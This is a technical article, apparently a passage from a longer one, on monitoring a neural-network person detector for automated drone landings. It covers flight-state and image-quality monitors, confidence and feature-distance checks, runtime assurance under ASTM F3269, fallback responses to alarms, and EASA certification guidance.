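In 4.6% of the images, the detector was wrong and the monitor rejected its result, which Dario and colleagues call the safety gain. In 15.6%, the detector was wrong but the monitor accepted its result (the residual hazard), and in 15.9% the monitor rejected a good result (the availability cost). The monitor therefore rejected more than three good results for every bad one. The detector was wrong on 22% of the images outside the limits and 20% of those inside, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught bad results in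 4.1% of the images instead of 4.6%.

The monitor correctly identified which synthetic images were outside the limits, since it had the exact position and attitude for each one, but the limits didn't separate easy images from hard ones. They did at Cochstedt, but most of DLR's flights outside the limits were far outside. Many of the rejected runway images may have been only just beyond the cone, where a detector can still work well. A developer should therefore compare the detector's errors on both sides of each limit before accepting the loss of availability it causes.

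### Normal readings, unusable images

Flight readings also don't measure image quality. Dario and colleagues added glare, blur, fog or noise to copies of their test images and left the position and attitude data unchanged. The share of images on which the detector was wrong rose from 20% to between 24% and 82%, depending on the type and strength of the damage. A flight-state monitor would have accepted and rejected the same images as before. It would also have accepted the images from DLR's flight with tape over the lens. Detecting a dirty lens or fog requires checking the image.

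## Monitoring the image itself

DLR's drone also carried a monitor for faults such as a dirty lens. It calculated the brightness, saturation, entropy and share of edge pixels of every camera image, each as a number between 0 and 1. Torens and colleagues chose these measures after interviewing experts on machine perception. Their software treated the detector's boxes as trustworthy only if this image monitor and the flight-state monitor both accepted the image.

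### Four numbers for each image

| Measure | Calculation | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean grey value of all pixels, divided by 255 | Under- or overexposure |
| Saturation | Mean colour saturation of all pixels, divided by 255 | Haze, which washes out colours |
| Entropy | How widely the grey values are spread, divided by its maximum | Low contrast |
| Edges | Share of pixels where the grey value changes abruptly | Blur |

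Three of the measures use a greyscale copy of the image, in which each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Saturation is how far a colour is from grey. Bare concrete has low saturation even in clear air, so haze over an airfield may reduce the image's saturation only a little.

If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

where the sum runs over all 256 grey values, and values that don't occur add nothing. H reaches its maximum of 8 when all the grey values are equally common, so the monitor divides it by 8. An image with only two grey values, each in half of the pixels, has H = 1 and scores 0.125. DLR's engineers used entropy because there is no standard measure of contrast. It is an imperfect substitute, since the formula ignores how far apart the grey values are. An image that is half black and half white has the same entropy as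 one split between two almost identical greys.

The monitor finds edges with a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. In its simplest form, the filter adds the grey values of the four adjacent pixels and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The pixel counts as an edge if the result is at least 25. For example, if the grey value jumps from 100 to 140 at the border of a painted line, the last dark pixel gives 100 + 100 + 100 + 140 − 400 = 40 and counts as an edge. If blur turns the jump into two steps (100, 120, 140), the result is 20 and the pixel no longer counts. A jump from 0 to 200 would still count after blur had spread it over eight equal steps. The measure therefore depends on the contrast in the scene as well as on sharpness.

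All four numbers describe the whole image. In the example camera's picture from 40 m, a standing person directly below covers about 110 of 1.2 million pixels, too few to noticeably change any of the four numbers, so the monitor can detect that an image is poor overall but not that a particular person is hard to see.

### Where to draw the line

The simplest method is to set fixed cut-offs, such as a minimum brightness. These remove extreme images, such as nearly black ones, but do not depend on what the detector has learned. A sharp picture of a forest easily passes a minimum for edge content, even if the detector was trained only on images of concrete.

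The alternative is to compare each image with the training images. Torens and colleagues calculate the four measures for every training image and fit a beta distribution to each measure. This is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to

x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1)

where a and b set the curve's shape. The engineer then decides how much of each end of the curve to cut off. One option is to reject an image if any of its four values falls in a cut-off end. With 1% cut off at both ends of all four curves, the monitor would reject up to 8% of images that are just like the training images.

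A single beta curve can also misrepresent mixed training data. DLR trained its detector on mountain photographs and on images from its own flights. If the mountain photographs have many edges and the flight images have few, the fitted curve may make an intermediate value look typical even though hardly any training image has it.

Checking each measure separately also misses unusual combinations. To catch these, DLR's engineers use the Mahalanobis distance

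d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the list of measures for the new image and μ is their average over the training images. The covariance matrix S describes how much each measure varies and how the measures vary together. With only two measures, this becomes

d² = (u² − 2·r·u·v + v²) / (1 − r²)

where u and v are the distances of the two values from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the measures.

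Suppose the training images have an average entropy of 0.80 and an average edge share of 0.20, each with a standard deviation of 0.04. The correlation is 0.9, because detailed scenes tend to have both many grey values and many edges. Two new images arrive:

| Entropy | Edge share | Standard deviations from average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.26 | +1.5 and +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.86 | 0.14 | +1.5 and −1.5 | 6.7 |

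None of these values is unusual on its own, since about one training image in seven would be at least as far from the average on a given measure. But the second image combines many grey values with few edges, as an out-of-focus image of a detailed scene does.

The engineer still has to choose a maximum distance. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which recognises unfamiliar drones by their radio signals, sets this limit at the average distance of the training examples plus three standard deviations. If the two measures in the example follow a normal distribution, this rule gives a limit of about 3.2. It would accept the first image, reject the second, and reject about 0.6% of ordinary images.

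### The tape on the lens

DLR tested the four measures on images from the flight with three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The edge share was at most 0.01 in these images and at least 0.1 in the comparison images, so any cut-off between those values would have rejected every taped image and none of the comparison images. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely differed between the two sets.

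This is expected from the formulas. Shuffling an image's pixels at random would not change its brightness, saturation or entropy, because these measures ignore where the pixels are. Blur mostly spreads light between neighbouring pixels, and only the edge measure compares neighbours.

The test covers one severe, artificial fault at one airfield, and Torens and colleagues don't report how well the detector worked through the tape. The test also doesn't show whether the monitor would detect moderate motion blur, which affects the image in only one direction and leaves edges along that direction sharp, whereas tape blurs it in every direction. It is unclear whether the comparison included the two flights at 15 m/s, which were the most likely to have motion blur. The article's text compares the taped images with all the others, but a chart caption mentions only flights within the ODD. If the fast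 flights were included, none of their images fell below 0.1, and the cut-off that catches the tape would have accepted them all.

Plain backgrounds could cause false alarms, because fresh snow or a newly painted pad may have few edges even in a sharp picture. The check could also miss a real problem. A patch of mud covering a tenth of the lens could hide a person, yet it would lower an edge share of 0.20 only to about 0.18. Calculating the edge share separately for each part of the image would make such a patch easier to detect.

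The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring for slow changes as well as sudden ones. An operator could compare the edge share over the same vertiport from month to month. A steady decline might reveal a lens getting dirty or scratched long before any single image crosses the cut-off.

### The same measures on runway images

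Dario and colleagues rebuilt DLR's monitor, with beta distributions for the four measures, for their runway detector. They fitted it to images of 22 runways and tested it on the same images as their flight-state monitor, which show 79 other runways, with and without simulated damage:

| Damage | Detector wrong | Share of wrong results rejected | Share of right results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
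| None | 20% of images | 20% | 19% |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Defocus, weak | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Defocus, medium | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76% | 79% |
| Overexposure, weak | 28% | 85% | 80% |
| Noise, weak | 32% | 100% | almost 100% |

On undamaged images, the monitor was hardly better than rejecting images at random. It rejected 19% of them, far more than the 8% or less expected from 1% cut-offs, possibly because the runways were new.

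The monitor responded to how much the damage changed the four measures, which poorly predicted how much it harmed detection. Medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the detector's errors, yet the monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without damage. Medium fog added only six percentage points to the error rate, but the monitor rejected 79% of the images. The noise result also suggests that two faults could mask each other. Noise adds edges and blur removes them, so a blurred image from a camera at high sensitivity could have an ordinary edge share.

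### Confidence and internal features

Other monitors use signals from the detector itself. The simplest checks the confidence scores. If the drone acts on boxes that score above 0.5, for example, the monitor could raise an alarm for any box between 0.2 and 0.5 so that the drone takes a second look. In the blur tests by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, YOLOv11 gave at least 15% of people only a low-scoring box when the blur was 16 pixels long.

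A confidence monitor can't help when the detector draws no box around a person. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring detectors for laser scans, points out that detectors also make mistakes with high confidence. Missing boxes are a bigger problem on a landing pad, where an empty list of boxes is the normal result, than on a runway approach. During an approach, the picture should contain exactly one runway, so an empty list is a warning.

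Monitors can also check whether the detector's boxes are plausible. In the example camera's image from 40 m, people are about 14 pixels wide, so a "person" 60 pixels wide is implausible. A person who disappears for one image and then returns was probably still there. These checks catch false alarms and intermittent misses, but not a person the detector misses in every image.

Feature distance doesn't need a box. As a detector processes an image, its inner layers turn the pixels into a long list of numbers, called features, that describe shapes and textures. The monitor stores the centre c of the training images' features and calculates how far the new image's features z are from it:

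distance = √( (z₁ − c₁)² + (z₂ − c₂)² + … + (zₙ − cₙ)² )

Chen and Wang (2025) tested this with street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their monitor saved computing time by reusing features that the detector, YOLOv5s, already calculated. Distances were about 180 to 200 for training images, 220 to 260 for other simulated towns and 260 to 280 for unrelated photographs. When they added more than 20 levels of noise, the distance rose and the IoU between detected and true objects fell.

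This negative correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding noise makes an image both stranger and harder to process. The two quantities would move in opposite directions even if distance couldn't be used to distinguish good results from bad ones among ordinary images. Chen and Wang suggest a cut-off of about 240. Among images with distances from 235 to 245, rejecting those the monitor flagged raised the mean IoU from 0.0284 to 0.0354. Both means are so low that the detector was nearly useless on these images, though Chen and Wang describe the change as a 24.6% improvement. They did not test the method on images from real driving.

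Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor based on internal signals. It takes the numbers from the detector's last layer for each correct detection in the training images, sorts them into groups and stores the range of values in each group. In flight, it rejects a detection whose numbers fit none of the groups. On undamaged images, it rejected 20% of the wrong results and 8% of the right ones, a much better ratio than the four image measures. But it performed badly on damaged images. With strong noise, it rejected 6% of the wrong results and 46% of the right ones.

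*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, in which researchers first identify the internal features that a landing network relies on. In flight, the monitor discards the network's answer if those features are absent, even when the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high.

### Unusual images and wrong results

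*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues against judging monitors by how well they recognise unusual images. A network can handle an unusual image correctly, and rejecting that image only reduces availability. The network can also fail on an image that closely resembles its training images, and a monitor that looks for unusual images will miss that error.

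Guérin and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. It was right on 94% of the original pictures, and on 80%, 55% and 38% as they made the pictures brighter in three steps. Nobody can say objectively at which step the pictures become out of distribution. If a monitor rejected every picture at the first step, four out of five rejections would be unnecessary. They therefore want monitors to be scored by the errors they catch. Whether a monitor should reject a picture then also depends on the network, as it should, because a better network makes fewer errors on the same pictures.

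The objection also affects how engineers build monitors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that networks usually get some of their own training images wrong, so a monitor fitted to all the training images would learn to accept images like the ones the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving those images out produces better monitors, and Dario and colleagues likewise stored only correct detections.

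One reply is that a correct result on one unusual image doesn't justify relying on the next. If nobody has tested the detector in fog, a developer can't claim that it works there. Dario and colleagues argue that high rejection rates for damaged images are acceptable because such images are rare. This is reasonable for a cracked lens but less so for fog at a coastal vertiport where fog is common. An operator there would do better to collect images in fog and extend the ODD.

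A second reply is that a monitor trained to predict errors can itself fail on unfamiliar images. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested such a monitor on everyday photographs taken mostly from the ground. They labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector, YOLOv8, missed at least one person. Their monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It learns to convert each set of features into a list of 64 numbers, so that the two lists are similar when the detector has found everyone and different when it has missed someone.

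They set all the monitors to a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that they should reject one in twenty of the photographs on which the detector found everyone:

| Monitor | Recall in accepted familiar photographs | Recall in accepted unusual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Three monitors for unusual features | 65.1% to 65.5% | 29.8% to 32.8% |
| Trained to predict misses | 84.5% | 34.2% |

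The results on familiar photographs strongly support Guérin and colleagues. Monitors that looked for unusual features did little better than chance at telling safe photographs from unsafe ones. The recall figures imply that at least two-thirds of the people the detector missed were in photographs the trained monitor rejected. The results on unusual pictures, which included sketches, paintings and scenes in bad weather, support the second reply. The trained monitor had only a small advantage on these pictures, and the detector still missed about two-thirds of the people in the ones the monitor accepted.

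The trained monitor must also run DINO alongside the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues expect this to slow the system considerably and suggest checking only every few images. Neither they nor Dario and colleagues tested drone images of people, so their error rates can't be applied to a landing pad.

Dario and colleagues combined the two approaches. After applying their flight limits, they used simple image measures to remove badly damaged images, then checked the rest with a monitor of the detector's internal signals. On undamaged images, the three monitors together rejected 48% of the wrong results and 39% of the right ones. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the wrong results, so most of that 48% came from rejecting so many images. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

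DLR engineers Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger (2025) have since responded to the objection in *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection*, which describes a process for selecting simple image properties that can reveal both ODD violations and images on which the network fails.

Counting the errors a monitor catches can still mislead about safety. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) gives the example of a drone choosing an emergency landing site. A monitor that rejects every site catches all the dangerous ones but leaves the drone nowhere to land, so it makes more sense to compare the sites the drone chooses with and without the monitor. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) studied three monitors by their practical safety benefit and found their monitored landing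 system much safer than simply opening a parachute.

### Which faults each monitor catches

| Fault | Flight-state monitor | Four image measures | Detector's confidence or features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone too high or tilted too far | Yes, if its readings are right | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| Heavy blur or noise over the whole image | No | Yes | Only some of the errors |
| Moderate motion blur | Only if it estimates blur from speed, rotation and exposure time | Untested | Untested |
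| Dirt on a small part of the lens | No | Unlikely | Untested |
| Person with a low-scoring box | No | No | Yes, by confidence |
| Person without a box in an ordinary image | No | No | Perhaps, if trained on the detector's misses |

Missing a person is the most dangerous of these faults for a landing aircraft, and a monitor trained on misses needs many examples of them. Zimmermann and colleagues had about 64,000 labelled photographs for training and tuning their monitor, whereas DLR has labelled 587 images from its flights. Larger collections of drone images with labelled people could supply more examples, but the developer would first have to run the landing detector on those images, because another detector would miss different people.

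## What follows an alarm, and what aviation authorities require

When a monitor rejects an image of the landing pad, the aircraft still has to land. DLR's prototype had no link to the autopilot, so an operator on the ground had to decide how to respond. An aircraft that lands by itself needs a planned response to every alarm. The usual design is runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor can disable a complex function and switch to a fallback.

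### Runtime assurance

The idea is older than today's neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to control systems of the late 1990s and early 2000s, in which a simple, dependable controller protected a more capable one. The standards body ASTM published a standard on it for drones in 2017 and revised it four years later. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, divides the design into five parts:

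| Part | What it does | In the landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job, but lacks the usual aviation evidence that it is dependable | The detector |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the trusted parts use them | Rejects frozen or impossible height readings |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects a fallback | Flight-state monitor and image monitor |
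| Switch | Passes on exactly one output at a time | Passes on the detector's result or the fallback's command |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Hovering, climbing, diverting or a pilot |

One of ASTM's examples is the system that keeps US Air Force F-16s from flying into the ground. The pilot is the complex function. An autopilot takes over when a crash is imminent and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

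ASTM uses two boundaries. Crossing the inner one activates the fallback, and crossing the outer one means the design has failed. The gap between them has to be wide enough for the whole recovery. Suppose an aircraft descends at 2 m/s and must not go below 20 m without a valid check of the pad. If the monitor takes 1 second to raise an alarm and the autopilot takes another second to stop the descent, the aircraft loses about 3 m, so the inner boundary can be at 23 m. If a pilot has to react to the alarm first, and that takes another 5 seconds, the aircraft loses about 13 m and the inner boundary has to be at 33 m.

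Torens and colleagues point out that most users of the standard apply it to software that steers the aircraft. A monitor can recognise a dangerous steering command from the command itself, but it can't recognise a missed person from the detector's output, because an empty list of boxes is also the normal output when the pad is clear. DLR's engineers therefore extended the design to monitor the detector's inputs, which are the flight state and the image.

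The fallback is also different. A backup controller can fly the aircraft, but DLR has no simpler program that can take over finding people. The fallback therefore has to change what the aircraft does, because it can't provide better detections.

ASTM also requires designers to work out where the protection applies:

coverage = (states where a fallback works) ∩ (states where a monitor works)

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. If the flight-state monitor works at every height but the aircraft can divert only with at least four minutes of battery left, diversion does not cover states with less battery than that. Designers then have to add another fallback or forbid the operation in those states.

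For a monitor to work in this sense, it has to detect the complex function's errors. DLR's monitors instead detect unsuitable conditions, and the detector still missed about one mannequin in eight within its limits. Runtime assurance doesn't address these misses, so the detector itself has to be good enough within those limits. ASTM warns designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

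According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted parts (the monitor, switch and fallback) need the same level of assurance as the task that the complex function performs. In return, developers can update the complex function without repeating as much of the certification. This benefit is smaller for a detector because retraining can change the heights at which it works, as the *Archangel* experiments showed. The monitor would keep enforcing the old limits until someone measured the new ones.

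### An empty list is not an empty pad

The simplest response to an alarm is to suppress the detector's output. The landing software then receives no bounding boxes, just as it does when the detector searches a good image and finds nobody. If the software treats an empty list as permission to land, the drone could land with someone on the pad.

The switch should therefore report a status for the pad instead of a list of boxes:

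| Monitor | Boxes | Pad status |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the image | One or more | Occupied |
| Accepts the image | None | Nobody found |
| Rejects the image | None | Unknown |
| Rejects the image | One or more | Unknown, with a possible person |
| No result in time | None | Unknown |

The aircraft may land only after enough recent images have the status "nobody found". A crashed detector or a broken cable produces no such images, so either failure prevents the landing without a special rule.

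Torens and colleagues suggest suppressing all of the detector's output after an alarm, but this may discard useful information. If 40% of the mannequins in their flights were inside the limits, about half of the boxes outside the limits were on real mannequins. Such boxes are too unreliable for automatic decisions, but they can show a pilot where to look. Suppression also affects DLR's video stream, which shows the number of people detected. A zero there is misleading while the monitor is rejecting images.

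The status also has to expire, because DLR's detector is outside its limits below 20 m and the rest of the descent takes 10 seconds at 2 m/s. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 14 m in that time. From 20 m, the edges of the example camera's picture are only 9 to 12 m from the centre of the pad, so somebody just outside the last valid picture could be under the aircraft when it touches down. A fence around the pad or a second detector for low heights would solve this, but a monitor alone can't, because it would raise an alarm at 20 m on every landing.

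### Choosing a response

Suppressing the output leaves the aircraft in the air with an unknown pad below it, so something else has to follow:

| Response | Helps with | Doesn't help with |
|---|---|---|
| Hover and look again | A gust, or a brief reflection | A dirty lens, or a person too small to detect |
| Return to a height within the limits | An aircraft that is too high or too low | An image that is poor from every height |
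| Divert to another pad | Local fog or snow, or a person who stays on the pad | A dirty lens, or a nearly empty battery |
| Hand over to a pilot | A clear image that the detector can't handle | A poor image, or a lost video link |

The response should depend more on the cause of the alarm than on a fixed order of preference. A dirty lens will still be dirty after the aircraft diverts, so the aircraft needs a second camera or a pad that people on the ground have checked. An aircraft that has drifted too high, to 55 m, only has to descend, and its detector can start again within seconds.

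Hovering is attractive because it keeps the other choices open, but only while the battery lasts:

time left to hover = battery time − time to divert and land − reserve

Suppose the battery will last another 6 minutes and the next pad is 3 km away. At 15 m/s, the flight there takes 200 seconds and the landing another 40. If the aircraft keeps 60 seconds in reserve, it can hover for one minute before it has to divert or start using that reserve.

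When there are several fallbacks, ASTM requires a scheme for prioritizing them, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk. The choice has to change during the flight, because hovering may carry the lowest risk when there is a minute to spare but a high risk when there is no time left. A fallback must also be available when the monitor selects it, so the software should keep checking whether the next landing pad is free and within reach.

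### Going back to the detector

Someone has to decide in advance whether the detector may resume once conditions are good again. Torens and colleagues leave open whether a single alarm should rule this out. Ruling it out is simpler, but the detector would rarely be available if the aircraft often left the limits briefly. ASTM requires the monitor to support a return to the complex function, but notes that a return is sometimes undesirable.

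It also makes sense to let the cause of the alarm determine when the detector resumes. After a gust, it can resume as soon as the camera is level. If the height sensor froze or the lens is dirty, it should stay off until someone has inspected the aircraft. When the detector resumes, the count of valid images should restart from zero, because a person may have walked onto the pad while it was off.

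Recovery margins prevent an alarm from switching rapidly on and off near a limit, but alarms can still recur in a slower cycle. The aircraft descends, a gust triggers an alarm, the aircraft stops and waits, and then the next gust arrives. Stopping can also trigger an alarm, because hard braking tilts a fixed camera beyond 10°. Each cycle uses battery, so the software should allow only a few attempts before diverting the aircraft.

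### The pilot as fallback

After an alarm, DLR plans to disable the automatic landing and hand control to a pilot, who can always see the camera image. ASTM accepts a human as the fallback. Handing over to a pilot works when the image is good and only the detector is unreliable, for instance over unfamiliar ground, but it works much less well in fog or with a dirty lens, because the pilot relies on the same camera.

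A pilot also has limited time. If one pilot supervises 20 aircraft that each land three times an hour, and 5% of landings end in a handover, the pilot gets three handovers an hour. At 40%, the pilot gets 24. If each takes two minutes, they fill 48 minutes of every hour, and the pilot will often face two at once. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic.

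A strict monitor can cause this kind of overload. The three combined monitors that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images rejected 41% of undamaged images. If rejections were independent and a landing required ten accepted images in a row, only about one in 200 ten-image sequences would pass. If the ten accepted images didn't have to be consecutive, collecting them would take about 17 images, or just over a second at DLR's rate. In practice, rejections depend on the scene, so the same monitor may accept nearly every image at one pad and almost none at another. Passengers bound for the second pad would be diverted daily. Each diversion means a longer flight and a landing with less battery, so beyond some point a stricter monitor makes the flight less safe.

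ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate in the aircraft's specification. But as Torens and colleagues point out, it gives only general guidance on where to put the thresholds and leaves the designer to decide when and how to switch.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's 2024 concept paper has no chapter on alarms, but several of its objectives apply to them:

| Subject | What EASA asks of the developer | In the landing task |
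|---|---|---|
| ODD | Define its parameters and trace them to the operational domain (OD) | Trace the detector's 20 to 50 m to the aircraft's 0 to 100 m |
| Inputs | Monitor whether they stay within the ODD's ranges and distributions | Check the flight state and the image |
| Outputs | Monitor performance and confidence | Look for implausible boxes and low scores |
| User | Give timely warning of unsafe conditions, and procedures for responding | Warning lamp, and training in what to do when it lights up |
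| Records | Save the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | Images, boxes, flight state, alarms and the pilot's actions |
| Remaining risk | Add protection where the other evidence falls short | Disable the automatic landing and hand over |

When developers trace ODD parameters to the OD, EASA expects some to have no counterpart at aircraft level, such as camera blur caused by vibration. In exceptional cases, a parameter's range may also be wider in the ODD than in the OD, if that improves the trained model. For example, a developer might include images from 110 m in the ODD of a detector that never flies above 100 m.

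Monitoring a distribution takes data from many flights, because no single reading can show that a height has become too common. If 2% of the training images came from below 25 m but an operator's aircraft now take 30% of their images there, every altitude reading is permitted, yet the detector is often working at heights where it has had little training. EASA wants developers to use recorded data to look for this kind of drift.

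The records also serve accident investigators, so EASA anticipates onboard memory that survives a crash. Recording should start no later than the AI system does. Uncompressed colour images from DLR's detector would take up about 55 megabytes a second, or 3.3 gigabytes for a one-minute landing. Compression would save most of that space but could remove the few pixels that show a person, and investigators would then lack the image that the detector processed.

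EASA also wants systems that share tasks with a human to diagnose failures and propose solutions. A message such as "Too high, descend to 45 m" is more useful to a busy pilot than "ODD violated".

EASA accepts the extra protection in the last row of the table, such as a monitor with a conventional backup, where a developer can't fully explain the network or complete the evidence about its training. This protection can't replace missing parts of the safety assessment. DLR's team worked through selected objectives and did not attempt full compliance. Werner and colleagues report that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools for meeting these objectives, so developers have to find their own methods.

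### An ODD written for assurance

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of tracing an ODD. The system uses a camera on the ground to detect intruding drones up to 800 m away, so its limits can't be used for a landing aircraft. Despite its title, the paper describes part of a development process based on draft guidance, not a certified product.

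They started with scenarios from experts, such as a drone approaching over a town on a clear winter afternoon. From these they derived an ODD for the whole system, and then one for the part that contains the network:

| System | Network |
|---|---|
| Intruders 0.5 to 1 m in size | Boxes 20 to 400 pixels across, 95% of them no more than 100 |
| Intruders may enter from any side | Positions spread evenly over the image |
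| Sunny to slightly cloudy | Average brightness within a set range |

Checking the second column against the training images showed that 70% of the objects in the original collection were in a narrow area at the centre of the picture. A network trained on it might have learned to detect drones mainly there and missed those at the edges. Belcaid and colleagues added backgrounds around the images and cropped them at random positions until the objects were evenly spread. This and other changes more than tripled the size of the collection.

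The new images fix the positions but show no new drones, so they are much less useful than the same number of new recordings. The team also split the images into training and test sets after this step, so the test scores will be too high unless they kept all versions of each original image in the same set.

An engineer could convert DLR's height limits in the same way, from metres to the width of a person in pixels, and compare the result with the training images.

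### Guidance, proposals and binding rules

Although the 2024 concept paper isn't binding, it can matter to an applicant, because EASA may refer to it in an individual certification project.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation was due to close in February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference still described the first notice as a proposal.

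EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. An air taxi that decides by itself whether to land fits this description better than DLR's prototype, which only assists an operator.

An industry working group is writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, which SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. In June 2024, Belcaid and colleagues expected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025. An article by Torens and colleagues, published in September 2025, still described the standard as a future result of the working group.

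The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) belonged to the group that helped EASA draft the 2025 proposal, and an FAA software specialist co-wrote Nagarajan and colleagues' paper on runtime assurance. The FAA has also published a report on neural networks that guide small aircraft to a runway. None of these documents is a binding FAA rule for detectors like DLR's.

Drone operators in the EU must follow Implementing Regulation 2019/947. To support the regulation, EASA has adopted text based on version 2.5 of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method that matches safety requirements to the risk of each operation. An operator can use SORA to justify limits on height, speed and area. But Belcaid and colleagues note that it doesn't address how to build machine learning into a safety-critical system.

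### Do low-risk uses need new rules?

Torens and colleagues cite work arguing that existing methods are enough for most low-risk uses of machine learning. They also cite studies that adapt DO-178C, the established standard for aircraft software, and add protective design features. These studies aim for assurance level C, the middle of five levels. New rules take years to write, and extra paperwork about training data adds little safety when a drone flies over an empty field.

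DO-178C doesn't account for how much a network depends on its data. A developer can show that the software runs as designed even if the network inside it was never trained on a person lying down. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA calls it unsuitable to use "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can understand or track. It also rejects the idea that the label "AI" justifies less control.

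EASA takes a position between these. It wants the effort to match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. It suggests that software tools that aviation organisations use may need no special qualification if someone independently verifies every output.

Whether existing assurance methods are enough depends more on how much the operation relies on the detector than on the type of technology or the size of the drone. If a pilot inspects the pad anyway and the detector only draws attention to possible people, existing methods will probably suffice, because a miss leaves the pilot no worse off. If a "nobody found" result from the same detector authorises a landing, the operation needs evidence about the detector's recall and training data that the older standards don't require. Runtime assurance doesn't remove that need, because its monitors can't catch most misses in ordinary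 images.

A pilot can come to rely more on the detector even if the software doesn't change. After seeing it get a thousand landings right, the pilot may stop looking closely at the pad. An approval that depends on the pilot's independent check should therefore include a way to test whether the pilot is still checking, such as occasionally placing a mannequin on the pad and hiding the detector's boxes.
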